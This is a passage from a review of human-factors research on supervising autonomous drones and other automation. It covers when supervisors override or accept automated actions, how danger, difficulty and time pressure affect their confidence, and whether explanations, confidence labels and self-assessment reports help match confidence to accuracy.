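The published figures for this comparison are inconsistent. The averages are 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person, which appear to be log-odds. Converted to rates, they would mean that participants changed their answer in about 87 per cent of disagreements with the algorithm and 61 per cent of those with the person, far above the overall rate of 29.5 per cent. If the model instead counted answers that participants kept, the rates of change would be 13 and 39 per cent. These are much closer to the overall rate,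 but they would mean that participants changed their answer more often when the person disagreed. Participants trusted the algorithm more, which supports the reported finding that they changed their answer more often when the algorithm disagreed. The raw data are public, and counting the reversals for each adviser would show which interpretation is correct.

Participants in the advice experiment did not rate their own confidence. Disagreement with a machine may lower people's confidence more because the machine seems more certain, but these experiments do not test that directly.

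### When a drone contradicts a ground vehicle

A supervisor may also have two machines that disagree with each other. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) had 33 people watch simulated transport runs by a self-driving ground vehicle. A drone flew about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle and sent back pictures.

In the scenarios the researchers analysed, the ground vehicle's camera showed a clear passage. The drone's picture showed either the same clear passage or an obstruction, which was a truck or fallen logs. In one of the two missions, the vehicle then stopped, and participants chose whether to take over or let it continue. They never had to drive it by hand or see the result of their choice.

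Each participant made four decisions in each condition. They took over in 42 of 132 decisions (31.8 per cent) when the pictures conflicted and in 10 of 132 (7.6 per cent) when they matched. Confidence in these decisions, rated from 1 to 7, averaged 6.36 with matching pictures and 6.02 with conflicting ones. In the other mission, where the vehicle decided for itself, participants' confidence in its decisions fell much further, from 6.59 to 5.39.

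Two differences complicate this second comparison. Participants saw the vehicle drive on when it decided for itself, but the scenario ended as soon as they made the decision themselves. They also rated the system's decision in one mission and their own in the other, much as in the forced and free trials of Vantrepotte and colleagues.

The thesis does not report confidence separately for taking over and continuing, so it can't show whether overrides felt less certain. A takeover in this study is also an unusual override, because the supervisor rejects the ground vehicle's plan but agrees with the drone's picture. That agreement could support their confidence, whereas a supervisor who stops a descent because they suspect the airspeed sensor has no second machine agreeing with them.

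Participants' confidence in their own decisions fell only slightly, perhaps because they did not much trust the drone's picture. They rated the reliability of its information at 3.18 out of 7, against 5.73 for the ground vehicle's, and knew that the drone had passed the spot earlier. Under the formula for disagreement, a source that people think is barely better than chance should hardly change their confidence. Also, in every conflict the obstacle existed only in the drone's picture, so an attentive participant could learn to ignore it.

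### Would a human adviser have the same effect?

Lower confidence after an override could come from disagreeing with any second opinion. Holbrook's participants lost 8 to 10 points when they kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement, and anyone who thinks an adviser is better than chance has reason to lose some confidence when that adviser disagrees. Higher confidence after accepting needs no special explanation either, since people often accept what they already thought was right. To show that automation has its own effect, researchers would have to find that a machine's disagreement lowers confidence more than a person's does, or that its agreement raises it more.

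None of these experiments compares how a machine's agreement or disagreement changes confidence with how a person's does. Holbrook and colleagues used only robots. Horowitz and Kahn included human advisers, as did Colombatto and Fleming in their advice experiment, but both teams recorded only whether people changed their answers.

A suitable experiment would give everyone the same advice and randomly attribute it to a human supervisor at another ground station or to the drone's software. Participants would rate their confidence before and after the advice. On some trials they would rate it twice with no advice, to measure how much ratings change without it. They would also estimate how often each adviser is right.

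If confidence fell equally after disagreement with the person and with the software, there would be no reason to attribute the fall to automation. If it fell more with the software, participants could be responding to the machine label itself or to a belief that the software is more accurate. If that belief were the cause, the difference should shrink among participants who rate the two advisers as equally accurate. If it did not shrink, the label itself would seem to matter.

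Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched most often for a human when the adviser was described as thoroughly trained, but more often for the AI when training was described as incomplete. An experiment that used only one of these descriptions might find a preference for people or for machines, depending on which one.

An experiment comparing a real person with software would also need a large sample. Online participants who stuck to their decision when the most humanlike of Holbrook's robots disagreed lost 10.6 points of confidence, compared with 7.1 points when the least humanlike robot disagreed. Detecting that 3.6-point difference required two groups of about 140 people, each making 12 decisions. The difference between a real person and software might be larger, but an experiment with 15 people per group, like the one in Liverpool, would probably fail to detect it.

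## Varying the danger of the decision

A supervisor who overrides a drone's descent over an empty estuary may feel fairly sure of the decision. The same supervisor may feel less sure, or surer, over a town, where the instruments and the disagreement with the drone are the same but a mistake could do more harm. Researchers have to set up this comparison deliberately, because the dangerous moments of a real flight are often confusing and rushed as well.

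*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes a mid-air collision in 2002 between a passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automatic warnings called for one aircraft to descend and the other to climb. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the first aircraft's path, told the second aircraft's pilot to descend as well, and the pilot obeyed the controller. A mistake could kill everyone on board, two sources of advice conflicted, and the pilots had little time. The accident alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

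### Danger, difficulty and time pressure

Danger is how much harm a wrong decision would do, and difficulty is how likely a wrong decision is. Time pressure depends on how long the supervisor has compared with how long they need. All three often rise together, but they can vary separately. For example, landing in clear weather with every instrument agreeing is dangerous but fairly easy, while guessing which of two equally good routes an expert would prefer is hard but harmless.

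A researcher can vary one of them alone by changing one feature of an event and keeping the rest the same. For the unexpected descent, the researcher could do this as follows.

| To vary | Change | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The cargo named in the briefing: spare tyres or petrol | Displays, height, options, time |
| Difficulty | A second airspeed reading: steady or erratic | Cargo, height, options, time |
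| Time pressure | The length of the pause: 45 seconds or 10 | Cargo, displays, height, options |

Height has to stay the same throughout, because a drone close to the ground is both more dangerous and shorter of time.

The researcher should also check that participants noticed the change in danger. They can ask how much harm a mistake would do, and the answers should differ between tyres and petrol. Rachel Stuck developed and validated scales of perceived risk, including one for the risk in the situation, for her 2020 doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology. To check difficulty, it is better to test people who don't know the cargo, because those who know about the petrol may make more mistakes through fear or distraction, even if the task is no harder.

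With two settings for each feature, every event has eight versions. Nobody should see the same event twice, so different participants get different versions. If 60 people take part, about 30 see each event with tyres and about 30 see it with petrol. The comparison then no longer depends on which events the researcher called dangerous.

Some experiments separate parts of this. In *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust*, people found their way through mazes of varying difficulty under time pressure, with a navigation aid of varying reliability. The mazes posed no physical risk, so the task concerns difficulty and time pressure rather than danger. McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, randomly assigned people to a stress condition and an incentive condition. They induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory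 procedure for making people anxious, and used money as the incentive. Separating stress from motivation is useful because danger both raises the stakes and frightens people, and these two effects could influence confidence differently.

### When danger changes the right answer

Raising the danger can also change which decision is right, even if the instruments stay the same. Let p be the probability that the drone's action is wrong, as the supervisor judges it. Let H be the harm from accepting a wrong action, and N the cost of overriding a sound one. The expected cost of accepting is pH, and the expected cost of overriding is (1 − p)N. Overriding is the better choice when

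p > N / (H + N)

The supervisor should accept only if the probability that the drone is right is at least H / (H + N). A supervisor who is 80 per cent sure that the drone is right should therefore accept only if H is no more than four times N.

| Harm from wrongly accepting, compared with a needless override | Sureness needed to accept | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Accept |
| 3 times as great | 75% | Accept |
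| 9 times as great | 90% | Override |
| 99 times as great | 99% | Override |

The supervisor reads the displays the same way in every row, but the better choice changes once the harm is large enough. A researcher using an answer key written for spare tyres would wrongly mark a cautious override as an error when the cargo is petrol. The researcher has to either keep the right answer fixed by raising H and N in the same proportion, or ask the experts for a new answer at each level of danger.

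The table also makes a confidence rating harder to interpret. A supervisor who overrides when the harm is nine times as great still thinks the drone is probably right. They might be very sure that overriding was the best decision but quite unsure that anything was wrong with the drone. In the Liverpool study, Wheatcroft and colleagues asked people to pick the best decision for the briefing and rate their confidence in it. A participant who instead rated the chance of a fault would have given low ratings to sensible precautions, mostly during the dangerous events.

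### Danger in the Liverpool flight

Wheatcroft and colleagues write that their variation in danger was "designed to induce decision difficulty", because decisions with dangerous implications can be harder to make. The more dangerous events were therefore also harder on the whole, so their results reflect both danger and difficulty. They allowed 45 seconds for every event, although harder events may need more time.

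| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, out of 10 | 8.08 | 8.00 | 7.48 |
| Share of decisions right | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| Confidence minus share right, in points | +8 | +4 | +13 |
| Mean confidence-accuracy correlation | .40 | .23 | .07 |

All three measures were significantly lower at high danger than at low or medium danger. None differed significantly between low and medium danger, so the three danger levels worked more like two.

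Participants were less confident at the more dangerous events, but their accuracy fell further than their confidence. Between medium and high danger, confidence fell by about 5 points out of 100 and accuracy by about 14. Between low and high danger, the falls were about 6 and 11. These sizes depend a little on how the rating scale is converted, but accuracy falls further under either conversion used earlier. People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, even when the questions involve no danger, such as those about a city's population. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. Difficulty alone could therefore have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy.

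The fall in the correlation is more worrying for a control room. At high danger the average was .07, with a standard error of about .06, so the ratings carried almost no information about which decisions were right. The lower share of right decisions does not explain this, because it was closer to half, which by itself would raise the correlation. Working backwards, right decisions had ratings roughly 0.9 standard deviations above wrong ones at low danger and only about 0.1 above at high danger. (The article gives p = .016 for the effect of danger on the correlation, but the F value beside it, 7.96, implies about .0006.)

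A single misleading event among the seven dangerous ones could account for much of this. If most people chose the same plausible but wrong option and rated their confidence 9, nearly everyone's correlation would fall, regardless of how danger affects self-knowledge in general. Having sixty participants doesn't rule this out, because they all faced the same event.

The averages for confidence and accuracy have the same weakness. Suppose the share of people who get an event right varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 20 points, which would be unremarkable. The difference between two sets of seven events then has a standard error of

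20 × √(1/7 + 1/7) ≈ 11 points

That is about as large as the fall in accuracy from low to high danger. Another team could write seven different dangerous events and find that people did better on them.

The control group's results are what one would expect if some harmless events required knowledge of aviation routine. People in this group, who had no flying or gaming experience, got 61 per cent right at low danger, 74 per cent at medium and 59 per cent at high, so they found the low-danger events about as hard as the high-danger ones. The other three groups got between 75 and 78 per cent right at low danger. The groups' patterns did not differ significantly (p = .349), so the control group's pattern may be due to chance.

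Wheatcroft and colleagues write that the fall in the correlation "validates the categorisation of decision danger". The fall is better evidence that the events differed in difficulty. To validate the danger levels, they would have needed to ask participants how much harm a wrong decision could do.

### Automated and manual events

By the per-event averages worked out earlier, confidence fell from low to high danger by 1.2 points at manual events (from 8.60 to 7.43) and by 0.3 points at automated ones. The fall was significant at manual events (t(59) = 5.63, p < .001) but not at automated events (p = .019), because the researchers had set a threshold of .01 to allow for multiple comparisons.

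Each manual figure rests on only two events, so the figures are weak evidence that danger unsettles people about taking over much more than about leaving the drone alone. One dangerous event that baffled people could account for the whole fall, if confidence averaged 6.3 in that event and stayed at 8.6 in the other. If average confidence varies between events by one point, as assumed earlier, the difference between two pairs of events has a standard error of one point, so a fall of 1.2 would not be unusual.

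The groups also differed in a way the researchers did not test. Controls' confidence fell by 1.1 points at the manual events but did not fall at the automated ones. Professional pilots' confidence fell by 0.9 points at the manual events and 0.7 at the automated ones. Perhaps experienced pilots see the danger in doing nothing, while novices assume the software will handle it. Another study would have to test this, since this one had only 15 people in each group and few events.

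The discussion in the article contradicts these results. Wheatcroft and colleagues write there that danger increased confidence in manual decisions, but in their table the total fell from 17.20 to 14.87. They also write that the effect of danger was most evident in decisions to leave the drone in control, but the fall there was smaller and was not significant at their corrected threshold. Anyone citing the study on this point should use its tables.

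### Naval decisions with the opposite result

The same Liverpool researchers got nearly the reverse pattern with a different task. Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018), in *Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators*, had 60 people with no naval experience act as operators in a warship's operations room. Participants watched a simulated radar screen showing aircraft tracks, a coastline and a no-fly zone. At each of 30 events, they had 20 seconds to choose one of three options and rate their confidence from 0 to 5. Four naval warfare experts had helped write the scenario and agreed on the best option for each event.

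Ten events had low criticality, ten medium and ten high. Criticality here means decision danger, or how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A new track on the screen was a low-criticality event, and an aircraft showing hostile intent was a high-criticality one.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight: share right | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| Drone flight: confidence, as a share of the maximum | 81% | 80% | 75% |
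| Air defence: share right | 36% | 49% | 53% |
| Air defence: confidence, as a share of the maximum | 75% | 70% | 73% |

Accuracy rose with criticality. Confidence was highest at low criticality, but the only significant difference was between low and medium. That effect was small. The article reports a partial eta squared of .55, but the F value implies about .05, so a zero is probably missing.

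In the drone flight, people were most overconfident when danger was high. But in the air-defence task, the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest at low criticality, at 39 points, compared with about 21 at the other two levels. Confidence ratings were almost unrelated to whether decisions were right, with an average within-person correlation of .02. Participants' average confidence was 71 per cent of the maximum on right decisions and 72 per cent on wrong ones.

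Adams-White and colleagues suggest that people apply more attention and effort when the consequences are greater. That would explain the air-defence results, but not why the drone supervisors did worse at the dangerous events. The supervisors could still have put more effort into those events, if other differences between the events had a larger effect on their performance.

The events are the more likely explanation. An aircraft behaving in a hostile way gives a novice a much stronger clue about how to respond than a new track does, and the experts had written three options of "reasonable equivalence" for each event. Participants averaged 36 per cent accuracy at low criticality, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so they may not have known naval routine. Overall accuracy, 45 per cent, was well above chance for three options, although the researchers describe it as just below.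 Participants may also have felt safe choosing between harmless alternatives and reported that feeling as confidence.

Adams-White and colleagues cite the earlier drone study as support for the idea that criticality affects performance. Criticality affected performance in both studies, but in opposite directions. Neither experiment varied the consequences while keeping the event the same, and danger was related to difficulty differently in the two sets of events, so the results don't conflict about the effect of danger.

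The naval task also provides evidence about time pressure. The researchers fitted the 30 events into 20, 30 or 45 minutes, depending on the group, and gave the faster groups more aircraft to watch. People in the 20-minute group reported feeling significantly more hurried, but accuracy, confidence and overall reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Everybody still had 20 seconds for each decision, so the study did not test the effect of having less time for a single decision, which is the pressure a supervisor faces when a drone is losing height.

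Across all participants, those who reported a heavier workload were less confident (r = −.42), and those who felt they had a better grasp of the situation were more confident (r = .63). Neither rating was significantly related to accuracy. Supervisors in a busy control room may therefore be more hesitant without making worse decisions, but participants guessed too often for this study to be a good test.

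### Does danger make people rely on automation less?

The air-defence task had no autonomous system to accept or override. Other researchers have directly studied whether people rely on machines more or less when the stakes are higher, and their findings conflict.

Wheatcroft and colleagues summarise *Designing for Human Centred Systems* (Perkins, Miller and colleagues, 2010) as reporting that people showed more confidence in automation when risk was low and tended not to rely on it when risk was high.

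On the other side, they cite Lyons and Stokes (2011), *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, they correctly report that people facing high risk relied less on a human adviser and so preferred the automated one. In their discussion, they cite the same experiment as evidence that people rely less on automation when risk is high.

In that experiment, 40 people chose a route for a military convoy. A human adviser recommended a route, and an automated map supplied its own information. The researchers created low, moderate and high risk by changing how exposed the routes were to attack. Participants followed the human adviser less when the risk was high. Lyons and Stokes think this suggests more reliance on the automation, but they infer that reliance from the move away from the human. Participants' stated intentions to rely on the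 human rather than the machine did not change.

A shift towards relying on the map may have had little to do with attitudes to machines. If the map in the high-risk scenario showed more danger along the adviser's route, avoiding that route was a sensible response to the evidence. To isolate the effect of risk, the researchers would need to keep the map and the advice the same and change only what the convoy stood to lose.

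Pearson and colleagues repeated the convoy task online with 126 students. They objected that the earlier study's human adviser may not have been consistent from one trial to the next, and that its sample of 40 people limited its statistical power. Each student made one choice among three routes. A map showed where bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active, and implicitly favoured the route with the fewest threats. An intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another route. Neither the map nor the officer favoured the third.

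Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more (β = .23, p = .004). Trust in the map was unrelated to perceived risk, but students who reported a heavier workload trusted it less. Pearson and colleagues present this as a direct contrast with Lyons and Stokes, but the studies measured different things. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and counted choices, whereas Pearson and colleagues did not vary the risk but asked people how risky the situation felt and analysed trust questionnaires. A student who believed the officer's warning would naturally rate the route as more dangerous, so trust may have raised perceived risk rather than the other way round.

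Both studies also offered a human adviser as the alternative to the machine, whereas a drone supervisor's usual alternative is to fly by hand. Someone who abandons a human adviser for a map in a dangerous situation might equally abandon an autopilot for their own judgment if they believe they fly well.

In *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, Satterfield compared trust in an autonomous teammate at low and high risk in two experiments. The evidence that trust falls as risk rises was mixed. Failures during training had a clearer effect, lowering people's trust in the automation. This difference is reasonable, because an operator who sees the software fail learns something about how well it works, while one who is told the cargo is dangerous learns only how bad a failure would be.

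Khan and Buck (2019), in *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building*, report on a project about people's emotional reactions to a drone system. Participants who imagined a high-risk scenario expected to feel more nervous, resentful and lonely, and less happy and proud, than those who imagined a medium- or low-risk one. These predicted feelings don't show whether an operator would override the drone, since an anxious supervisor might take over to regain a sense of control or leave the drone alone for fear of making things worse.

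This evidence doesn't show whether danger in general makes supervisors rely on automation less or more. Part of the disagreement may be about H and N in the earlier formula. People should take over sooner if danger mainly raises the harm from trusting a faulty machine, and later if it mainly raises the harm from a clumsy takeover. Reporting only that risk was "high" doesn't tell the reader which of these harms increased. The drone game by Xie and colleagues complicates this further, because people were more willing to delegate to a drone whose risk-taking matched their own appetite for risk.

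### An emergency-landing button

A more recent experiment, reported in *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), puts participants closer to the supervisor's position. They watched an autonomous drone system while the researchers subjected it to controlled disturbances, and they could step in by triggering an emergency landing. The simulation was hardware-in-the-loop, meaning that it included real equipment.

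The strength of the disturbance significantly affected whether people intervened, but their reaction times did not differ notably. The researchers also found that perceived risk was decisive in whether people intervened. They propose that people have an implicit threshold of perceived risk above which they stop watching and press the button.

Participants don't have to fly the drone after pressing the button, so their confidence in their own flying should matter little. But a strong disturbance is both more dangerous and easier to notice than a weak one, so the result again doesn't separate the effect of danger from that of difficulty. Participants may have intervened more under strong disturbance just because they could see the problem.

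The reaction times are more surprising. In Gao and Lee's model from the first section, a preference for manual control builds up in steps until it crosses a boundary. If the preference starts at zero and we leave out the random term, its value after n steps is d × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where d is now the advantage of stepping in. With s = 0.1 and a boundary of 1, a person never intervenes if d is 0.8, because the preference never reaches the boundary. They intervene at step 11 if d is 1.5, and at step 4 if d is 3. So a stronger disturbance should make people intervene more often and sooner.

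The experiment found a change only in how often participants intervened. They may have watched for a while, judged the situation once and then decided, which would fit a threshold without a gradual build-up. Another possible explanation is that reaction times exist only for people who pressed the button. Under a weak disturbance, these may be mostly the nervous or quick participants, whose speed would hide the slowness of everyone else. Comparing the same people's times across disturbances would help, if enough of them pressed the button every time.

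### A threshold that moves with the phase of flight

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* describes a trust threshold that rises and falls during a flight. The paper reviews about 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023 on the team's two-seat aircraft, which could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. In the paper's account, a crew member's trust and trust threshold both lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the person takes over when the threshold rises above the trust.

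The threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft moves slowly and a mistake does little harm. It rose during take-off, fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or engine failure, and was highest during landing. During take-off and landing, the pilot's hands hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot, a visible sign of the higher threshold.

This rule is like the formula above, in which a supervisor should accept only if they are confident enough that the drone is right, and needs more confidence when a wrong acceptance would do more harm. A supervisor can therefore trust the drone as much as ever and still take over when the danger is greater. This makes the number of takeovers a poor measure of trust if some flights were more dangerous than others.

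The evidence for the rule is weak, however. Three engineers and two pilots estimated their own trust levels and thresholds after the flights, while looking at recordings. They based these estimates partly on when they had disengaged the autopilot. If a pilot infers from a takeover that their trust had dropped below the threshold, that takeover cannot confirm the rule. In a fair test, pilots would give both estimates before deciding, and researchers would check whether the estimates predict the decision.

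Factors other than danger also affected the threshold for taking over. Test pilots sometimes took over during taxiing, the safest phase, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. In test manoeuvres that deliberately shook the aircraft, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying by hand than when the software was flying, although they knew that the software had finer control.

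If a supervisor's confidence depends on how far their trust is from the threshold for accepting, more danger should make them less confident when they accept and more confident when they override. Take the supervisor who is 80 per cent sure that the drone is right. If wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent and they accept by a margin of 30 points. When greater danger raises the threshold to 75 per cent, they accept by only 5 points. At 90 per cent they override by 10 points, and at 99 per cent by 19.

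The Liverpool averages do not show this, since confidence fell more at the manual events than at the automated ones. But those averages probably include everyone who saw a manual event, whether or not they overrode the drone, and the events differed in difficulty as well as danger. A researcher could test the prediction by using the descent with either tyres or petrol on board, keeping the displays identical, and comparing the confidence of supervisors who accept and supervisors who override under each cargo. The comparison should also account for how sure each person was, before learning about the cargo, that the drone was right. Otherwise, supervisors who switch from accepting to overriding when the cargo is petrol would change the average in both groups, even if nobody else's confidence changed.

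## Displays and training meant to match confidence to accuracy

A supervisor should be more confident before accepting a drone's action when the danger is greater, but this stricter standard helps only if confident judgments are more likely to be correct. Designers have tried to match confidence to accuracy more closely by changing what the ground station shows, and training might also help. These aids can target wrong acceptances, wrong overrides or both. An aid that only makes people more willing to accept the drone's actions will reduce wrong overrides but increase wrong acceptances.

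| Aid | What it gives the supervisor | When | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The calculations behind a recommendation | With the recommendation | Both, if the supervisor checks the calculations |
| Confidence label | How likely the recommendation is to be right | With the recommendation | Wrong acceptance when the label is low, wrong override when it is high |
| Competence report | How well the machine is likely to do a whole task | Before the task | The same, for the whole task |
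| Prompt to check | The picture or reading that the drone acted on | As the drone acts | Mainly wrong acceptance |
| Trend and status display | How readings are changing, and what the software is trying to do | Throughout the flight | Both |
| Training with feedback | Which past decisions were right | Before real flights | Both |

### Explaining a recommendation

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested explanations and confidence labels in one experiment. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions, deciding each time which of two uncrewed vehicles was better suited to search an area. The answer depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, the weight given to each of these factors, and conditions such as rain along the route.

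Software called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. Its recommendations were right on 75 per cent of missions.

For half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar charts of the scores and the adjustments made for conditions on the route. When the Recommender was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect, so participants could find the error by comparing the charts with the map. A tenth of the right recommendations also contained a harmless error, so that participants couldn't rely on rejecting every recommendation with a visible mistake.

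The published rates give the following numbers of errors.

| Errors per 100 missions | Limited explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides, including any missions that ran out of time | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Wrong acceptances | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Total | 17.5 | 13.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer overrides of correct recommendations. Participants accepted 91 per cent of correct recommendations with the full explanation and 86 per cent with the limited one. (One summary table in the article swaps these two rates.) They rejected wrong recommendations at almost the same rate, 73 per cent with the full explanation and 72 per cent with the limited one, even though the full explanation showed the evidence of the error. Participants may have used the charts more to see why a recommendation made sense than to look for mistakes.

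The full explanation also cut the average time for a correct decision from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds, lowered reported workload and slightly raised trust. The limited explanation did less well. Participants got about 83 per cent right in 20 practice missions without any recommendation. With the Recommender and a limited explanation, they were faster but no more accurate.

Participants didn't rate their confidence in their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether explanations brought confidence closer to accuracy. Faster decisions and higher trust suggest people felt surer. If so, they may also have felt surer of their wrong acceptances, which the explanations hardly reduced.

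Tatasciore and colleagues warn that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. They found no significant increase among their own participants, but they cite an earlier study by Bhaskara and others, involving several uncrewed vehicles, in which people with more transparent displays rejected fewer wrong recommendations.

### Why the confidence label added so little

Of the 131 participants, 67 also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 60 and 90 per cent, and the labels were accurate. Participants who saw the labels clearly noticed them but did no better overall than those who didn't see them.

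| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| All decisions that were right | 82% | 88% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

A low-confidence label made people more cautious, with fewer wrong acceptances but more wrong overrides. A high-confidence label had the opposite effect. The label's effect on accuracy was about the same with either explanation, although Tatasciore and colleagues had expected a low-confidence label to make people check the full explanation for errors.

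Even "somewhat confident" recommendations were right more than half the time, so participants who had checked nothing should have accepted recommendations with either label. The label could change the best choice only for participants who had checked and were unsure.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much that is worth. Suppose that checking gives a person evidence x, which averages d′/2 when the recommendation is right and −d′/2 when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the recommendation is right with probability q and the two errors are equally bad, the person should accept when

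x > −ln(q / (1 − q)) / d′

These participants had an average d′ of about 2. The best cut-off is then −0.55 for a recommendation that is right 75 per cent of the time, −0.20 for 60 per cent and −1.10 for 90 per cent. Someone who applied these cut-offs perfectly would be right on 87.3 per cent of missions without the label and 88.8 per cent with it. Chance differences between two groups of about 65 people could easily hide even this perfect user's gain of three missions in 200, so the result doesn't show that people misuse confidence labels.

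The participants' cut-offs were −0.23 for "somewhat confident" recommendations, which is nearly ideal, and −0.53 for "highly confident" ones, which is too cautious about accepting. The second figure is a rough estimate because each person saw only ten wrong recommendations with that label. Participants got 88 per cent of the "highly confident" missions right, but would have got 90 per cent right by accepting every recommendation. The full explanation improved people's readiness to agree by moving the average cut-off from −0.25 to −0.39, closer to the ideal of roughly −0.5.

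A confidence label is more useful when it can change the decision by itself. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots' decisions about ice. The system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its changing confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some of them always rejected low-confidence advice, which makes sense when three-quarters of it is wrong, but they also rejected the advice that was right.

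The 60 and 90 per cent labels could also be more useful when accepting a wrong recommendation is dangerous. If a wrong acceptance does three times as much harm as a wrong override, a supervisor should be at least 75 per cent sure before accepting. That threshold falls between the two labels, so a supervisor with no other evidence should accept only the "highly confident" recommendations. A label may also help a supervisor who is too busy to check everything. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of graded alarms, which did find benefits, gave people a second task to do at the same time.

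Any label can mislead operators because the software can report high confidence when it is wrong. In the unexpected descent, software that treats a false airspeed as true could show high confidence all the way down.

### Machines that forecast their own performance

The supervisor sees a confidence label when it is time to decide. Some researchers instead have the machine estimate its performance before a task begins. The supervisor can then plan to watch more closely or take over early, or decide not to assign the task.

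Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested how a robot's reports on its own proficiency affected 155 participants recruited online. Participants guided a simulated ground robot across a grid with obstacles, craters and debris. They could drive the robot, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time or abandon the task. The task also ended if the robot fell into a crater.

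Before some of the tasks, the software simulated the robot's journey 100 times and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The reported confidence had five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw reports based on the simulations, while others saw reports chosen at random. All participants also did tasks without a report.

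Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than without a report. The article describes the effect as moderate (V = .22), but the published test statistic and the number of tasks imply a V of about .15. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, which may explain some of the drop in failures. Abandoning a task could still be a good decision, because participants began each task with five bonus points and lost three for abandoning it but all five for failing.

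Participants did more of the driving themselves when the report was "bad" or "very bad". They tended to do so even when the report was random, so an inaccurate report could cause both wrong overrides and wrong acceptances. They had about four tasks with reports, which gave them little chance to discover that the random reports were worthless. Trust did not rise significantly with the simulation-based reports, and the researchers did not measure confidence in individual decisions.

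Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, moved the idea to a drone but tested only the algorithm. A simulated fixed-wing aircraft had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as possible, in calm air or in a wind of about 7 metres per second. The software simulated 25 flights in each condition and compared the outcomes with what a supervisor might ask for. Its score was

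score = (U − L) / (U + L)

U adds up the probabilities of outcomes that meet the target, and L does the same for outcomes that miss it. Both give more weight to outcomes further from the target. The score runs from −1 to 1 and translates into a label from "very bad" to "very good".

The simulated aircraft always visited three targets in calm air and averaged 2.5 in the wind. The software would therefore report "very good" confidence of visiting at least three targets in calm air and "fair" confidence of doing so in the wind. The score falls, as it should, when wind reduces the number of targets the aircraft visits. The researchers did not check the scores' accuracy against a separate set of flights.

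The label may mislead a supervisor. Suppose 20 of the 25 simulated flights visit exactly three targets and five visit none. Each success counts 1, and each failure counts 3 because it falls three targets short, so the score is (20 − 15) / (20 + 15) = 0.14. That earns the label "fair", which the article explains as an even chance, even though 80 per cent of the flights succeeded. A supervisor who took the explanation literally would be too ready to override. The label can also make a supervisor too ready to accept, because the simulations can miss rare failures. A failure that happens on 5 per cent of flights has a 28 per cent chance of not appearing in 25 simulations.

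Simulating the flights took about 47 seconds, which is acceptable before take-off but slow during a descent. Conlon and colleagues point out that a change in the weather or the mission can make a report out of date. A ground robot can stop while it calculates a new one, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. They also say it isn't obvious how to present such reports to drone supervisors.

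*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the framework that both studies build on. The framework assesses a machine's competence on five factors: its expected outcomes, its planning method, the quality of its model and data, how well its goals match the user's, and its past record. So far the researchers have worked out calculations for the first two, which they test numerically, without human participants. A supervisor facing a bad airspeed sensor would most need the check on the model and data, because simulations that start from a false reading can produce a reassuring forecast.

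### When users miss a drone's mistakes

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied explanations for people who watch several small drones search for a missing person. The interface showed a map, video from each drone, and a short message beside any drone that changed its behaviour. The message gave the event, such as mist, and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower. If the software's confidence was below a set level, a larger box added details and the video frames behind the decision.

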